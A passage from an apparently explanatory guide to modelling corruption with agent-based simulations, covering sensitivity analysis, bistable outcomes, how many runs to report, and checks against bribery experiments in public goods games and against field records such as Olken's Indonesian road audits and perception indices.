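| Fine 0.1 | 27% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Average | 38.5% | 25% | 31.75% |

The variance of the four results is 424. The variance of the two row averages is 333, so the fine's first-order index is 333/424, or 0.79. The variance of the two column averages is 46, so control's is 0.11. The remaining 0.11 is interaction, because more control reduces corruption only when the fine is 0.1. Adding the interaction to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.89 for the fine and 0.21 for control.

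The indices depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters as much as on the model, so they don't show that fines matter more than audits. If the second control probability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, nobody would be corrupt in that column under either fine, and the first-order index would be 0.85 for control and 0.08 for the fine. Readers therefore need to know the ranges to interpret a ranking of the parameters.

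A standard design needs $M(k+2)$ settings for $k$ parameters, where $M$ is often 1,000 or more. With seven parameters, $M = 1{,}000$ and 20 repeats per setting, that is 180,000 runs. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) mentions a COVID-19 model in which testing only two to four of the 14 parameters took more than 10,000 simulations. Free software, such as the SALib package used in *SSRCA* (2025), can draw the samples and compute the indices.

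Chance is a further difficulty, because two runs with identical parameters can end differently. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling* reports that one popular method, eFAST, wrongly attributed this random variation to the parameters. The usual remedy is to average several runs at each setting before computing the indices, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does for a model of infection. In a bistable model, however, averaging hides the main result. If half the runs end with everyone honest and half with everyone corrupt, the average is 50 per cent corruption, which occurred in none of them. It is better to analyse the share of runs that end in each outcome.

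Each output also needs its own analysis. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) tested five parameters of a simulation with two methods, Sobol indices and PAWN, and found that their importance varied with whether the output was inequality, income or the kind of game agents played. The effect of a parameter also depends on the output in the procurement table, where doubling the fine raises the share of corrupt officials from 5 to 38 per cent but barely changes the share of corrupt contractors.

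### Change the learning rule and the starting state

Borgonovo and colleagues applied their method to the Garbage Can Model, a well-known simulation of how organisations make decisions. They found that the most influential element was non-numerical, so an analysis confined to parameters would have missed it.

The procurement game has the same weakness. Doubling the bribe raises the officials' upper threshold under best reply, and by just as much under copying in proportion to the payoff gap when contractors are honest. Under "copy if better" with equal salaries, doubling the bribe does not affect whether corruption spreads among officials. With the same payoffs, one sensitivity analysis would therefore rank the bribe as important and another as irrelevant, so each learning rule needs its own analysis. Some parameters also apply only to certain rules, such as selection strength, which is part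 of the Fermi formula but has no meaning under best reply. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules* points out that standard methods assume that every parameter is present in every run, so a modeller who mixes rules in one sample will get unreliable indices.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, give the clearest warning that results can depend on a model's rules and run length. They rebuilt a famous 1986 simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each of its 20 players may cheat, which gains the cheat 3 and makes every other player lose 1. Anyone who sees the cheating may punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the cheat loses 9. Players may also punish those who let cheating pass, with the same losses, which is called second-order punishment. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations. The norm against cheating took hold every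 time, and he concluded that second-order punishment can protect a norm if starting conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm nearly always held, as Axelrod had found. In the long run, it usually collapsed, wherever the players started. Once cheating is rare, players who don't punish are seldom caught, so the willingness to punish fades and cheating returns. (The umpire game fails in much the same way, when players stop checking honest umpires.)

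Other changes also reversed the result. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the payoff losses from second-order punishment, for both punisher and punished, to a tenth, a level they consider more realistic. It did so too when two randomly drawn players competed for each place in the next generation, a rule that fits Axelrod's verbal argument as well as his own rule does. Surprisingly, raising the gain from cheating from 3 to 10 protected the norm in almost all runs, because more frequent cheating gave punishers regular occasion to punish.

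To test whether the result depends on the starting state, a modeller can start some runs with nearly everyone honest and others with nearly everyone corrupt. More thoroughly, the modeller can raise a parameter in small steps and then lower it again, starting each run from the state in which the last one ended. If the results on the way down differ from those on the way up, the model has two stable outcomes over the range of parameter values where they differ.

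### Parameters that change the kind of outcome

Bauzá, Soriano-Paños and colleagues (2020) used this up-and-down method in *Fear induced explosive transitions in the dynamics of corruption* to find a parameter that alters more than the amount of corruption. Their model has no payoffs and treats corruption as contagious. Honest people may pick it up from corrupt contacts, or may denounce those contacts, who are then ostracised for a while before they return as honest members of society. The parameter, intimidation, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the spread of corruption deters people from denouncing it.

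The simulations used networks of 1,000 people with four contacts each on average, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. With intimidation set to 0.4, corruption rose smoothly as it became more contagious. With intimidation set to 0.8, society jumped from honesty to corruption, and it did not return along the same path when corruption became less contagious again.

The simplified version of the model, in which anyone can meet anyone, gives the thresholds by algebra. With four contacts, a denunciation rate of 0.05 and a return rate of 0.75, they come out as follows:

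| Intimidation | Full honesty is stable if the corruption rate is below | Full corruption is stable if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 0.024 |

At the lower intimidation, honest and corrupt people coexist in a gap between the two thresholds. At the higher one, the two ranges overlap, so a society with a corruption rate of 0.03 can be wholly honest or wholly corrupt, depending on its past. At these rates, the overlap begins at an intimidation of about 0.63. The two ranges cannot overlap at any denunciation rate if intimidation is below $1/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.57 here, where $\rho$ is the return rate. Intimidation has no effect on the first threshold, so a researcher who started every run from an honest society and looked only for the first signs of corruption would conclude that intimidation doesn't matter.

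However, a sudden collapse into corruption is not evidence of intimidation. *Explosive adoption of corrupt behaviors in social systems with higher-order interactions* (Bretón-Fuertes, Clemente-Marcuello and colleagues, 2025) presents a model without intimidation, in which groups as well as single contacts can corrupt or denounce people. Strong enough group pressure also produced abrupt jumps and two stable outcomes.

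Liu and Chen's model of randomly chosen leaders has three possible outcomes: everyone contributes, everyone free rides, or the starting share of contributors decides. In the last case, contributors win if they exceed a tipping share. Liu and Chen varied the multiplier $r$, which they call economic potential, and the leader's strength $m$, which scales the fines. In their main example, groups have five members, a leader punishes with probability 0.2 and free riders bribe more often than contributors do. The advantage of contributing is then

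$$\frac{r}{5}-0.76+0.2\,m\,P(x),$$

where $x$ is the share of contributors and $P(x)$ the net effect of the fines. Without bribery, 0.76 would be 1. Solving for the point where the advantage is zero gives the tipping shares:

| Multiplier $r$ | Leader's strength $m$ | Tipping share, no bribery | Tipping share, free riders bribe more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 96% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% | 76% |
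| 4 | 2.5 | 74% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | 70% | 61% |

Bribery makes contribution easier to reach in every row, most of all in a rich economy with a weak leader. A stronger leader always helps when there is no bribery, but when there is, a stronger leader helps only in the poor economy and does slight harm in the rich one. This is why Liu and Chen conclude that rich economies need weaker leaders.

The sign of $P(x)$ explains this. When contributors are few, $P$ is negative because each pays a large part of the fines that the leader aims at contributors (60 per cent of the total). $P$ reaches zero when the share of contributors is 62 per cent, and is positive above that. A stronger leader moves the tipping share towards 62 per cent, lowering it from 83 to 76 per cent in the poor economy and raising it by a single percentage point in the rich one. The advice about weak leaders therefore rests on a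 very small effect. It also depends on how the leader divides the fines. In groups of five, a stronger leader always helps contributors if less than a sixth of the fines are aimed at them, and always harms them if more than five sixths are.

### What to report

A paper should state how many runs each result is based on, how long the runs lasted and how much their outcomes varied. The preprint of the procurement model reports shares of corrupt agents "for asymptotic times" but gives neither a run length nor a measure of spread.

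The number of runs depends on the difference that the modeller wants to detect. Secchi and Seri (2016) examined agent-based studies in management research and found that most had too few runs for reliable comparisons, while some had more than they needed. A common rule of thumb for comparing two settings is

$$\text{runs per setting}\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ the difference to detect. If runs differ by 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 64 runs per setting, and detecting 1 point takes 1,600. Too many runs bring a different risk, since with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

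A curve that looks flat does not show that a run was long enough, as Axelrod's simulation demonstrates. The modeller should make some runs at least ten times as long and check whether runs from opposite starting states end in the same place. If they don't, the paper should give the share that ended in each outcome. If half of 50 runs end in corruption, that share has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a reported change from 50 to 60 per cent may be due to chance.

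The paper should also report the parameter ranges, the learning rule, the rule for ties, and the settings at which the main conclusion fails.

### Can such a model give any result?

Bauzá and colleagues built a model with four parameters because, they say, games of corruption have so many that it is hard to draw general insights from them. A harsher critic would say that a modeller with enough free parameters can get any result they want. There is some support for this in the literature, where Liu and colleagues found that corruption can stabilise cooperation and Abdallah and colleagues found that corruption undermines it.

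The usual reply is that the ordering of outcomes in such a model may be robust even if the levels mean little. For example, more control may mean less corruption even if nobody can tell how much less. The one-at-a-time table supports this reply for control in this model. In all seven settings, raising the control probability never increases the total share of corrupt agents in equilibrium, although the control needed to end corruption ranges from 0.091 to 0.5.

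The finding that contractors are more corrupt than officials is less robust to changes in the parameters. It holds at a control probability of 0.1 in every setting where anyone is corrupt. But with a fine of 0.2 and a control probability of 0.15, 13 per cent of contractors and 40 per cent of officials are corrupt. Even with the other parameters at their published values, the order reverses once the control probability exceeds about 0.156. It is therefore as important to test which group is more corrupt as to test how much corruption there is. Liu and Chen's leaders are another case in which the direction of an effect depends on a second parameter.

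The algebra also limits which outcomes a choice of parameters can produce. In the procurement game, universal honesty and universal corruption can both be stable only if an official's cut of the surcharge is larger than the bribe, whatever the other parameters are. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a stable mix requires enforcers to receive more than free riders pay. Critics of the free parameters can therefore ask whether such conditions hold in practice, for example by finding out how large officials' cuts are.

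An auditor can use the ordering to judge whether more checks would help, but not to choose how many contracts to check. A control probability of 0.2 ends corruption in the published version of the game but leaves every contractor overcharging when the fine is halved.

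## Checking the model against experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as a model's rules assume, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every bribe. Sensitivity analysis cannot test this, since it only measures how much a conclusion depends on the model's numbers and rules. An experiment is a fair check only if its roles match those in the model, including details such as whether an official who takes a bribe may still punish the briber.

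### Leaders who change every round

In *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (2017), Muthukrishna and three colleagues added bribery to a public goods game with a leader who could punish. Their 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. In each round everyone received 12 points and paid 2 in tax, and the computer picked one member at random as leader. All members, including the leader, could put some of their remaining 10 points into the pool, and ordinary members could also offer points to the leader.

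The leader then made one choice for each member: accept the offer, spend tax money on punishing that member, or do nothing. Refused offers went back to the member, and unspent tax was lost. A member who paid $c$ into the pool therefore ended the round with

$$10-c-b-S\,t+m\,C,$$

where $b$ is the bribe the leader accepted, $t$ the tax points the leader spent on punishing this member, $m$ the marginal per capita return (MPCR) and $C$ the whole pool. Because the leader's choices were exclusive, $b$ or $t$ was always zero.

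Some groups played in a poor economy, with an MPCR of 0.3, and others in a rich one, with 0.6. The punishment multiplier $S$ was 1 for weak leaders and 3 for strong ones. Each group kept the same economy and leader strength throughout, and played four of these five versions in random order, for at least ten rounds each:

- no bribery
- bribery
- bribery, with the leader's own contribution shown to everyone (partial transparency)
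- bribery, with every contribution, every bribe and every decision by the leader shown, without names (full transparency)
- bribery, with the leader forced to put all 10 points into the pool

The instructions used neutral words throughout, so nobody read the word "bribe".

For each point that someone else puts into the pool, a leader earns 0.3 points in the poor economy and 0.6 in the rich one. For each point paid as a bribe, the leader earns a full point. In a group of six, the other five can therefore bring the leader at most 15 points through the pool in the poor economy and 30 in the rich one, but up to 50 through bribes. The researchers therefore predict that leaders will punish people for failing to bribe rather than for failing to contribute. They also predict that stronger leaders will raise contributions when bribery is impossible and lower them when it is possible.

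This argument has a gap, because members have already made their offers by the time a leader can punish, so punishing earns the leader nothing in that round. Any effect on later bribes mostly benefits other leaders, since in a group of six the same person leads the next round only one time in six. A leader who cared only about money would therefore accept any bribe, and even 1 point would protect a member from punishment. The algebra in the paper's supplement shows a gain for leaders who punish more, but only because it holds the punished player's payoff constant as the punishment grows. If that payoff falls by the amount of the punishment, the gain disappears. The prediction therefore holds only if leaders punish out of habit or principle, or care about what later leaders will receive.

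Bribery did lower contributions, by 25 per cent on average, or 1.4 of the 10 points. The model predicts that stronger leaders raise contributions when bribery is impossible and lower them when it is possible. In the results, stronger leaders barely raised contributions without bribery but clearly lowered them with it.

Strong leaders' odds of accepting a bribe were also 2.14 times those of weak leaders (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 3.36). The ratio of probabilities is smaller, so if weak leaders accepted a bribe in 40 per cent of their decisions, for instance, strong leaders would do so in 59 per cent. Strong leaders punished about as often as weak ones but took no action far less often, so the extra power mostly led them to take bribes when they would otherwise have done nothing.

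### What transparency did in the four settings

The table gives the change in contributions in standard deviations. One standard deviation was roughly 3.3 points.

| Setting | Effect of allowing bribery | Then showing the leader's contribution | Then showing everything instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor economy, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Poor economy, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
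| Rich economy, weak leader | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Rich economy, strong leader | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency worked best under strong leaders in the poor economy, where it restored nearly nine tenths of what was lost to bribery. In the rich economy it restored a little over half. Under weak leaders in the poor economy it had no effect, and showing only the leader's contribution made matters slightly worse.

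The game's parameters help explain the failure. In a group of six, the leader has 12 points of tax to spend, with which a weak leader can take away 12 points and a strong leader 36. A member who keeps all 10 points instead of contributing them gains 7 in the poor economy and 4 in the rich one.

| Economy | Deductions needed to deter all five others | Weak leader can take | Strong leader can take |
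|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 35 | 12 | 36 |
| Rich | 20 | 12 | 36 |

A weak leader in the poor economy can cancel the gain of only one free rider in five, so members who discover that their leader takes bribes can expect little from an honest one either. This arithmetic does not explain why transparency recovered a smaller share of the loss in the rich economy than in the poor one, even though a strong leader in the rich economy has far more power than needed.

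The table only weakly supports the claim in the paper's title that anti-corruption strategies may backfire. Only one of its eight transparency effects is both negative and statistically significant, and that effect is about a third of a point out of 10. Each setting had about 14 groups. It is safer to conclude that full transparency fails to help under weak leaders in a poor economy than that it does harm there.

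Forcing leaders to invest was meant to resemble Singapore's practice of linking ministers' pay to national income. The researchers treat the results with caution and report them only in the supplement. The payoffs give another reason for caution, because the rule makes the leader poorer without making other people's contributions more valuable to the leader. In the poor economy, a leader who has to contribute 10 points loses 7 of them, but still gets 0.3 points from each point that others contribute and 1 from each point of bribe. Raising the leader's share of the pool would represent performance pay better.

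Leaders who had lived in more corrupt countries were also more likely to accept bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were less likely to. The effect of having lived there appeared only after the researchers controlled for family background. The two measures are closely related, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, leaders with the same payoffs differ in ways that a model with one type of leader leaves out.

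The experiment provides no useful evidence about the effect of group size. The researchers included the number of members as a control in their regressions but did not vary it as a treatment. They also held the MPCR fixed, so groups of seven had a larger multiplier than groups of four (2.1 against 1.2 in the poor economy), a combination that can raise contributions in ordinary public goods games.

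### A judge who stays

A leader who serves for one round has no relationship to protect. In the game with three citizens and a judge, the roles are fixed, and the judge may accept a bribe and still punish the person who paid it. Buffat and Senn found that cooperation fell by 30 per cent when the punisher could be bribed, close to the 25 per cent fall in the game with changing leaders. Bribery can therefore reduce cooperation even when a bribe does not guarantee that the payer will escape punishment.

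Buffat and Senn trace the fall in contributions to two groups. Low contributors bribe the punisher, who then punishes them too mildly to discipline them, and they never raise their contributions. High contributors, whom this mild punishment fails to protect, become discouraged and gradually lower their contributions to the same level.

Most of the models in the earlier sections leave out the second group's reaction, because their players respond to payoffs and not to unfairness, but it is easy to add. Suppose one citizen, protected by a bribe, contributes 4 points in every round, and the other two start at 16 and then contribute the three citizens' average from the previous round. Those two citizens' contributions fall from 16 to 12, then to 9.3, and after five rounds to 5.6. One protected free rider has made both of them contribute less, although the judge has done nothing to them. A model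 in which players copy whoever earns more would also produce a decline, so to tell which process is at work, an experimenter has to control whether citizens see one another's contributions or earnings.

Freidin and colleagues found that bribery lowered cooperation only when the official was free to punish high contributors. One likely reason is that an official who can punish anyone can extort money even from high contributors, so contributing no longer protects them. Models that let the enforcer fine contributors, such as Liu and Chen's, therefore probably overstate the harm from bribery in countries whose courts protect people who obey the law.

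Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis provide figures that a modeller can use to set realistic levels. Their data come from 396 students in Venice, who formed 99 groups and played for 12 to 15 rounds. These are the averages per round:

| Behaviour | Average | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen's contribution | 10.0 points | 20 |
| Citizen's bribe offer | 2.1 points | 5 |
| Offers to the judge, in total | 6.0 points | 15 |
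| Bribes the judge accepted | 5.4 points | 15 |
| Deduction points the judge used | 2.2 points | 15 |

Judges accepted about nine tenths of the money offered, and 47 of the 99 never refused an offer. They left most of their power to punish unused. With average contributions, the judge's quarter of the pool came to about 12 points, more than twice the income from bribes. Judges would therefore have lost a lot if contributions had collapsed, which may be one reason citizens still contributed half their points. Bribery was possible in every group, so the averages don't show how much the groups lost because of it.

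The students played under four sets of rules. In the first, citizens saw everything that happened in their group. In the second, they saw contributions and punishments but not other people's bribes. In the third, a citizen could pay 3 points to see how the judge had treated the others in the previous round. The fourth kept this option and also let citizens sit out a round. A companion paper, *Escaping corruption*, compares behaviour under the different rules.

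The fourth version comes closest to the umpire model's case for transparency, in which players pay to learn about an umpire and can then leave. Citizens left in about a fifth of their rounds. In roughly one round in seven, at least two of the three left, and the judge lost both the pool and the bribes. But the citizens had no other judge to go to, so an honest judge could keep citizens but not attract them from a corrupt one. Even this version therefore tests only part of the umpire model.

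Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis ask whether people's behaviour in the game matches their opinion of how corrupt the country is. Among citizens, the two were unrelated. Judges who took more bribes and punished more tended to think the country more corrupt. On a four-point scale, the third of judges who accepted the fewest bribes gave an average rating of 2.61, and the third who accepted the most gave 2.88. The researchers asked the question after the game and had not planned this analysis, so the result cannot show whether the opinion or the behaviour came first. It is still a reason not to use one opinion survey to set the starting beliefs of both citizens and officials in a model.

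### Theft from the pool

Cagala and colleagues (2019) studied administrators who can take from the pool directly, which tests a different assumption from the bribery games. Selfish players contribute nothing even to an honest administrator, so the size of people's reaction to theft shows how strong their reasons other than self-interest are for contributing.

Contributors can react to theft only if they recognise it, which is hard when they do not know how large the budget was. In a laboratory game where managers could both embezzle and take bribes, more precise information about the budget reduced embezzlement but had no significant effect on bribery. The managers seem to have expected that low public investment could pass for bad luck when the budget was uncertain. Information about the budget does not expose bribes, because bribes are not paid from it.

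### Corrupt enforcers and trust between strangers

In most of the models so far, a corrupt enforcer does harm by weakening the threat of punishment. In *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people*, Spadaro, Molho and colleagues (2022) tested whether corruption also affects how much people trust one another. They ran five online studies with 1,808 participants in the United States.

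Participants in the first two studies watched what they believed were two people rolling dice in private and reporting the results. The second person earned money only if the two reports matched. Some participants saw ten matches in ten rounds, which is almost impossible without lying, and others saw only one match. The second person then became the punisher in a new game, in which the participant decided how much to risk on a stranger.

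Participants with a dishonest punisher trusted the stranger less, although the stranger had done nothing. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the second study was 4.91 with a dishonest punisher and 5.22 with an honest one. The researchers estimate that this loss of trust reduced the amount people gave to their partner by only 1.8 lottery tickets out of 100.

The first study also included people who saw someone cheat and then played under a different punisher they knew nothing about. They trusted the stranger somewhat less than people with an honest punisher did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Seeing anyone cheat may lower trust a little, whether or not that person is the punisher. In the other three studies, participants played the dice game with a real partner, whose honesty the researchers did not control. The more dishonest they thought this partner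 was, the less they trusted the stranger, with a correlation of −0.40. Some participants may be suspicious of everyone, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of corruption.

In their last two studies, Spadaro and colleagues also asked whether participants expected a dishonest punisher to punish less. This expectation helped to explain lower generosity in one study but not in the other. Weaker expected punishment and loss of trust can therefore occur together, and a modeller may want to include both. Loss of trust matters only if some players contribute because they expect others to. "Corruption" in these studies means lying for private gain, without bribes or favours, so the results bear more on dishonest enforcers in general than on bribery.

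### Making bribery attempts public

In *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment*, Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi exposed the people who paid bribes. They put 136 students in Rome into 34 groups of four. Each member received between 12 and 24 tokens, without the others knowing how many, and was required to contribute at least a third of them. Members could instead offer a bribe of 2 tokens to a computerised official and contribute nothing if the official accepted. They did not know the chance of acceptance, which changed every eight rounds.

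In each round, all four members said whether they would try to bribe the official. The computer then picked one of them and carried out that person's decision. In half the groups, only the chosen member learned the result. In the other half, everyone learned whether the chosen member had tried to bribe and whether the official had accepted, but not who that member was.

Members tried to bribe the official 61.2 per cent of the time when attempts were private and 45.5 per cent when they were public. Nobody could punish a briber, and the official had no conscience to appeal to. The gap was there from the first round, before anyone had received feedback, so it cannot have come from learning what others did. Corrado and colleagues think people dislike having their misconduct shown to the group, even anonymously.

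The role of beliefs is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Members of the public groups did expect less bribery from others, 1.49 attempts per round against 1.80 in the private groups. But people who bribe tend to assume that others do too, so the lower expectation may be a result of bribing less, not a cause. The paper also reports that participants in both kinds of group overestimated the number of attempts by more than 0.8. But its own bribery rates imply 1.84 attempts by the three other members in the private groups and 1.37 in the public ones. These figures are very close to what participants expected, so the experiment is not good evidence that people overestimate corruption.

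Less bribery did not increase contributions to the public good. Members contributed 40.4 per cent of their tokens in the public groups and 42.5 per cent in the private ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The design left little room for improvement, because only one of four members could escape contributing in any round and the official accepted about half of the attempts. Bribery therefore removed only about 7 per cent of contributions even in the private groups. Whether the measure looks successful depends on whether the model's outcome is bribery, which fell, or the size of the pool, which did not grow.

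### Why transparency works in some games and not in others

These experiments use the word "transparency" for quite different measures:

| Game | What becomes known | Who learns it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing leaders, partial | The leader's own contribution | All members | Change their own contributions and offers |
| Changing leaders, full | All contributions, bribes and decisions by the leader | All members | The same |
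| Computerised official | One member's attempt to bribe, and the result | All members | Change their own contributions and attempts |
| Citizens and judge, with paid information | The judge's treatment of the others in the previous round | The citizen who pays | Change contributions and offers and, in one version, leave |

Showing a leader's contribution reveals whether the leader sets a good example, but not whether the leader is corrupt. Leaders have no financial reason to set a good example, because nobody can punish them. Muthukrishna and his colleagues suggest that in the poor economy with weak leaders, members learned from this information that contributing little was normal. Full transparency also reveals the bribes, which may lead members to ask how much to pay instead of whether to pay, as Muthukrishna puts it in his 2018 article.

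In the game with the computerised official, by contrast, the public saw one decision out of four and learned little about how common bribery was, but every member now knew in advance that the group might see an attempted bribe. Disclosure can therefore affect both the person whose conduct it exposes and the people who read about it, and the two effects can work against each other.

A modeller can keep them apart with two numbers. Let $e$ be the share of people that players expect to bribe, $a$ the share that disclosure reveals, $k$ the strength of their wish to do as others do, and $s$ the deterrent effect of being seen. Disclosure then changes the share of people who bribe by

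$$k(a-e)-s.$$

With $k=0.5$ and $s=0.10$, for example, bribery falls by 30 percentage points if people expected 70 per cent of others to bribe and learn that only 30 per cent do, but rises by 10 points if they expected 30 per cent and learn that the true figure is 70. With these values, disclosure increases bribery whenever the true figure is more than 20 points higher than people expected. Disclosure is therefore riskier in a very corrupt place where people do not know how corrupt it is than in one where everybody already assumes the worst.

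The remaining difference is what people can do with the information. In the game with changing leaders, an exposed leader usually becomes an ordinary member again in the next round and has no office to lose. Transparency could work there only by changing what people thought proper, or by encouraging the next leader to punish free riders. The second requires a leader with enough power, which fits transparency's failure under weak leaders in the poor economy. In the Roman groups, each member could respond to publicity alone, by not offering a bribe.

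These experiments don't test what transparency would do if citizens could dismiss an official or take their business elsewhere, so a modeller who gives players that power is making a claim that goes beyond the evidence here. Hoeft and Mill's *Abuse of power* (2024) studies power and transparency together in a public goods game with centralised punishment. The two belong together because the value of information depends on who can act on it.

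### Comparing a simulation with an experiment

The first run should use the experiment's payoffs, roles and group size, with bribery switched off. Many models fail at this stage. If selfish players choose their best reply and the enforcer never punishes, nobody contributes. Participants in the game with changing leaders contributed about 5.6 of their 10 points when bribery was impossible. A model in which contributions start at zero cannot reproduce a 25 per cent fall in them. It needs players who contribute for some reason other than money, or an enforcer who punishes despite gaining nothing immediately.

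The next comparison is between the changes a model predicts and those seen in an experiment. Liu and Chen's model of randomly chosen leaders is well suited to this because its two main parameters, the economy's potential and the leader's strength, are the two that Muthukrishna and his colleagues varied. In the model's main example, bribery makes full contribution easier to reach whether the economy is rich or poor and the leader weak or strong, but in the experiment it lowered contributions in all four settings. The model also predicts that stronger leaders help in a poor economy even when bribery is possible, but in the experiment they reduced contributions there.

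The mismatch arises because a bribe never protects the payer in Liu and Chen's model, whereas a leader in the experiment who accepted a bribe could not punish the briber. Changing that one line of the payoffs would be better than adjusting the parameters until the curves match.

The experiments are less of a challenge to the model by Liu, Chen and Szolnoki in which bribery stabilises cooperation. Enforcers in that model depend on bribes and disappear without them. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives leaders and judges their power to punish whether or not they receive bribes, so bribery could only divert them from enforcement. To test that model, an experimenter would have to let participants choose whether to become enforcers, charge them for it, and compare sessions with and without bribery.

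The experiments lasted between 10 and 24 rounds per version, while simulations often report what happens after thousands. A modeller should compare the experiment with the first 10 or 20 decisions of the simulated players and treat the long-run results as an untested prediction. An experiment that shows no cycles of corruption and honesty is not evidence against the umpire model, because the model's cycles may take far longer than a laboratory session.

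Holding some data back also helps. A modeller can use two of the four combinations of economy and leader strength to estimate the unknown numbers, such as the strength of selection or the share of players who contribute on principle, and then predict the results for the other two. A model that fits all four only after separate adjustments for each explains very little.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026) had language models play 4,320 games of this kind, and disclosure again had mixed effects. Such runs are a cheap way to look for settings worth testing with people, but they are weak evidence about human behaviour because the models learned from human writing, including writing about games like these.

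None of these experiments tests the procurement model's central claim, which is about the number of colleagues an official can copy. The citizen and judge game has one judge per group, the Roman experiment uses a computer instead, and in the Canadian game ordinary members take turns as leader. A suitable experiment would seat perhaps 20 officials in one room, give each of them separate clients, and show some the earnings of one colleague and others the earnings of ten. The payoffs and the number of clients would have to stay the same, so that only the number of colleagues they could observe differed.

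## Checking the model against records of real corruption

Outside the laboratory, people hide their bribes, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as gravel that a village paid for but never received, tenders with a single bidder, or officials who spend more than they earn. Each kind of evidence corresponds to a different quantity in a model. For example, a modeller who confuses the share of money stolen with the share of officials who steal can fit the data closely with the wrong model.

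### What each kind of record measures

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages. After the villages built the roads, engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained, and surveyors checked prices with suppliers and wages with villagers. On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. Some material always gets lost in construction, so Olken built test roads without any theft and set the measure to zero for those roads. An error in that correction would shift the figure for all villages, so comparisons between groups of villages are more reliable than the 24 per cent figure itself.

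That figure is a share of money, so every village team might have taken about a quarter of its funds, or a quarter of the teams might have taken all of theirs. A model in which players are either honest or corrupt can represent only the second case.

The number of corruption cases that audits find depends on both how many officials are corrupt and how likely the audits are to catch them. Suppose 200 officials are corrupt and audits catch a tenth of them, or 20. If the government doubles the chance of being caught and this deters 50 of those officials, audits catch 30 of the remaining 150. Recorded cases rise by half even though the number of corrupt officials falls by a quarter.

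Observing payments directly shows the size and frequency of bribes. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis cite a study by Olken and Barron (2009) that recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments during truck journeys in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Tender data cover far more cases but show only warning signs. In *Revisiting the Link between Politicians’ Salaries and Corruption*, Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026) average six of these signs into an index from 0 to 1: closed procedures, no published call for tenders, very short advertising periods, very short decision periods, a single bidder, and spending concentrated on few suppliers. Any one of these can have an innocent cause, but the index predicts overpricing and agrees fairly well with surveys.

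| Record | Closest quantity in a model | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing funds | Share of the pool stolen | Waste can look like theft |
| Audit findings | Corruption multiplied by the chance of detection | More auditing produces more findings |
| Observed payments | Size and frequency of bribes | Observers reach few settings |
| Warning signs in tenders | Share of deals that may be corrupt | Honest tenders can look suspicious |
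| Reported experience of bribery | Share of citizens who meet a bribe demand | People conceal it |
| Perception index | Players' beliefs about corruption | News and elections change beliefs |

None of these matches the procurement model's main output, the combined share of officials and contractors who are corrupt. To compare the model with the records, the modeller would have to compute something observable from the simulation, such as the share of deals with a surcharge.

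### Why perception indices are a poor target

The best-known corruption figures are Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and the World Bank's Control of Corruption indicator. Both cover most countries every year and combine opinions, largely those of experts and business people. Their scores have no unit that a model could reproduce, so a simulation in which 27 per cent of agents are corrupt does not correspond to any particular score.

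People's opinions about corruption can also differ widely from their experience of it. Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, whose own experiment found no link between citizens' conduct and their ratings of the country, review the survey evidence. In Russia, the correlation between general perceptions of corruption and reported experience of bribery was only 0.09. In eight African countries, about 350 experts estimated substantially more petty corruption than over 35,000 households reported. In 45 democracies, perceptions shifted around elections while reported experience did not. Perceptions match experience much more closely in European surveys, so the gap depends on where and how researchers ask.

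Perceptions may not follow the scale of misconduct even when people have good information. Torres-Raposo and Duch (2025) had more than 5,000 people in Chile watch short videos about audits of their local government. The videos changed their beliefs about corruption, but by about the same amount whether the audits had found a lot of malfeasance or a little. Research by the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko infers bribes from how much public employees consume beyond their income. Over short periods, the popular corruption indices were only weakly correlated with this measure, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

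A perception index can still help set what players believe at the start of a simulation. In the previous section's disclosure formula, for instance, it could help set players' estimate of the share of people who bribe, but not the actual share.

### The level of pay

In the procurement model, the salary needed to keep an official honest depends on the control probability $c$. Rearranging the earlier threshold for officials who could extort a bribe $b$ from honest contractors gives a minimum salary of

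$$\frac{b\,(1-c)}{c}.$$

With the published bribe of 0.1, the necessary salary is as follows:

| Control probability | Salary needed | Multiple of the published average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

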